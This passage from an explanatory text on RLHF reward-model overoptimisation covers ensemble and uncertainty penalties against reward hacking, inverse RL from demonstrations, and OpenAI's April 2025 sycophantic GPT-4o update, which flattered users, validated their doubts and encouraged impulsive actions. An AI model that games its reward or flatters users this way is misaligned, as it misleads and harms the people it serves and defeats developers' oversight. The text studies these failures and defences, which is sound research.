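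*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a comparison of several such measures in which accuracy on human preferences best predicted the outcome of RLHF. This is compatible with findings that accuracy is uninformative, since the best of several measures may still predict poorly. A benchmark also tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training applies it to whatever the policy currently writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on the benchmark's answers may mislead when they differ substantially from the policy's, and the difference grows as training goes on.

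### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If the danger comes from answers unlike those in the data, a natural remedy is to lower the score wherever the reward model is uncertain. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

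Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

The average is over the reward models' scores, and here $b$ is also the weight of the KL penalty. The result approaches the plain average as $b$ grows and the lowest score as $b$ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly their average minus $1/(2b)$ times their variance.

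Suppose four of five reward models give our rare answer a 2 and the fifth gives it −4.

| Rule | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Full formula | −2.4 | −3.2 |
| Average minus variance$/2b$ | −2.8 | −6.4 |
| Lowest score | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Ordinary answers score 1, so under every rule the policy now gains nothing from the rare kind. At $b = 0.5$, the variance rule gives a lower score than any single model does. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the rule for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score. But with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

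If all five models give the rare answer a 2, every rule returns 2, so the ensemble doesn't help. This could easily happen, because the models usually learn from the same comparisons and may pick up the same misleading feature. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It cites earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, though the models in them still shared some failures.

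Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and penalise unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement between reward models. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its squared error from the score. They apply best-of-$N$ sampling to problems with known solutions. The table shows accuracy at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

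| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it. After its peak, accuracy still falls by 1.5 points on GSM8K and by 7.5 points on BBH-Hard. The last column shows that on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better than any use of its scores. Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K problems, so it is encouraging that the penalty also helped on other tests. However, the best strength for the penalty depended on the test, and finding it requires known solutions, which nobody has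 for open-ended advice or essays.

These methods keep the policy closer to familiar answers, so it misses good answers that are unfamiliar. The alternative is to ask people about the new answers and retrain the reward model, which is no longer offline learning. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

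### Rewards inferred from demonstration text

A learner can also apply IRL to example answers written by people, instead of to comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to use these answers, is a form of behavioural cloning that trains the model to reproduce them. An IRL method instead looks for a reward that scores the human answers higher than the model's own, trains the model on this reward, and repeats both steps.

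Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this approach can keep a model's answers more varied than ordinary fine-tuning does, without reducing task performance. The result is useful for imitation but, as with the robots, whether the inferred reward is safe to optimise is a separate question.

For a given prompt, let $p_H(y)$ be the probability that a person writes answer $y$ and $p_M(y)$ the probability that the model does. The score that best separates the two sources is

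$$\hat r(y) = \log \frac{p_H(y)}{p_M(y)}$$

If we train the model on this reward with a KL penalty of weight $b = 1$, the solution above gives $p_M(y) \cdot p_H(y)/p_M(y) = p_H(y)$, so the model writes exactly like the people. With a weaker penalty, it overshoots. Suppose people express doubt in 30% of their answers and the original model does so in 10%. The trained model expresses doubt in 62% of its answers at $b = 0.5$, and in 99% at $b = 0.2$. The reward fits the data perfectly, but it only encodes how people differ from the original model, so strong optimisation exaggerates that difference.

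A reward of this kind may also distinguish the sources by something unrelated to quality, such as spelling or layout. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar reduce this risk by comparing the original model's answers with its answers after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so that both sets come from similar sources. But demonstrations still contain few bad answers, which gives the reward model little evidence about how bad an unfamiliar answer is. The imperfect demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment supplied some of this evidence.

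### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers can easily measure overoptimisation in a laboratory because they know the true reward. Companies that deploy language models don't know it, and they rarely publish details of their reward signals. An exception is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of being honest or useful. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

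OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher weighted total once user ratings make up more than two thirds of the weight, even if neither signal changes and both accurately predict what they were built to predict.

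OpenAI's offline tests before release showed no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

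The case shows that a deployed model can do well on its developer's measures and still behave in ways the developer didn't want, but it can't show that the user ratings were the cause. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including new data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. To isolate the cause, the company would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn, and it reports no such experiment. It also gives no figures for the reward signals, so outsiders can't check whether a learned score rose while quality fell.

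It is also unclear whether a reward model made the kind of error that Fluri and colleagues describe. Their theorem concerns a reward model that is accurate on common data but wrong about something rare. Here the users in the trial apparently liked the answers, so a model of their ratings may have been right. If so, the mistake was to treat immediate approval as a measure of what is good for users, and more ratings of the same kind would not have corrected it. OpenAI's first statement, as quoted in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this reading, since the company wrote that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".
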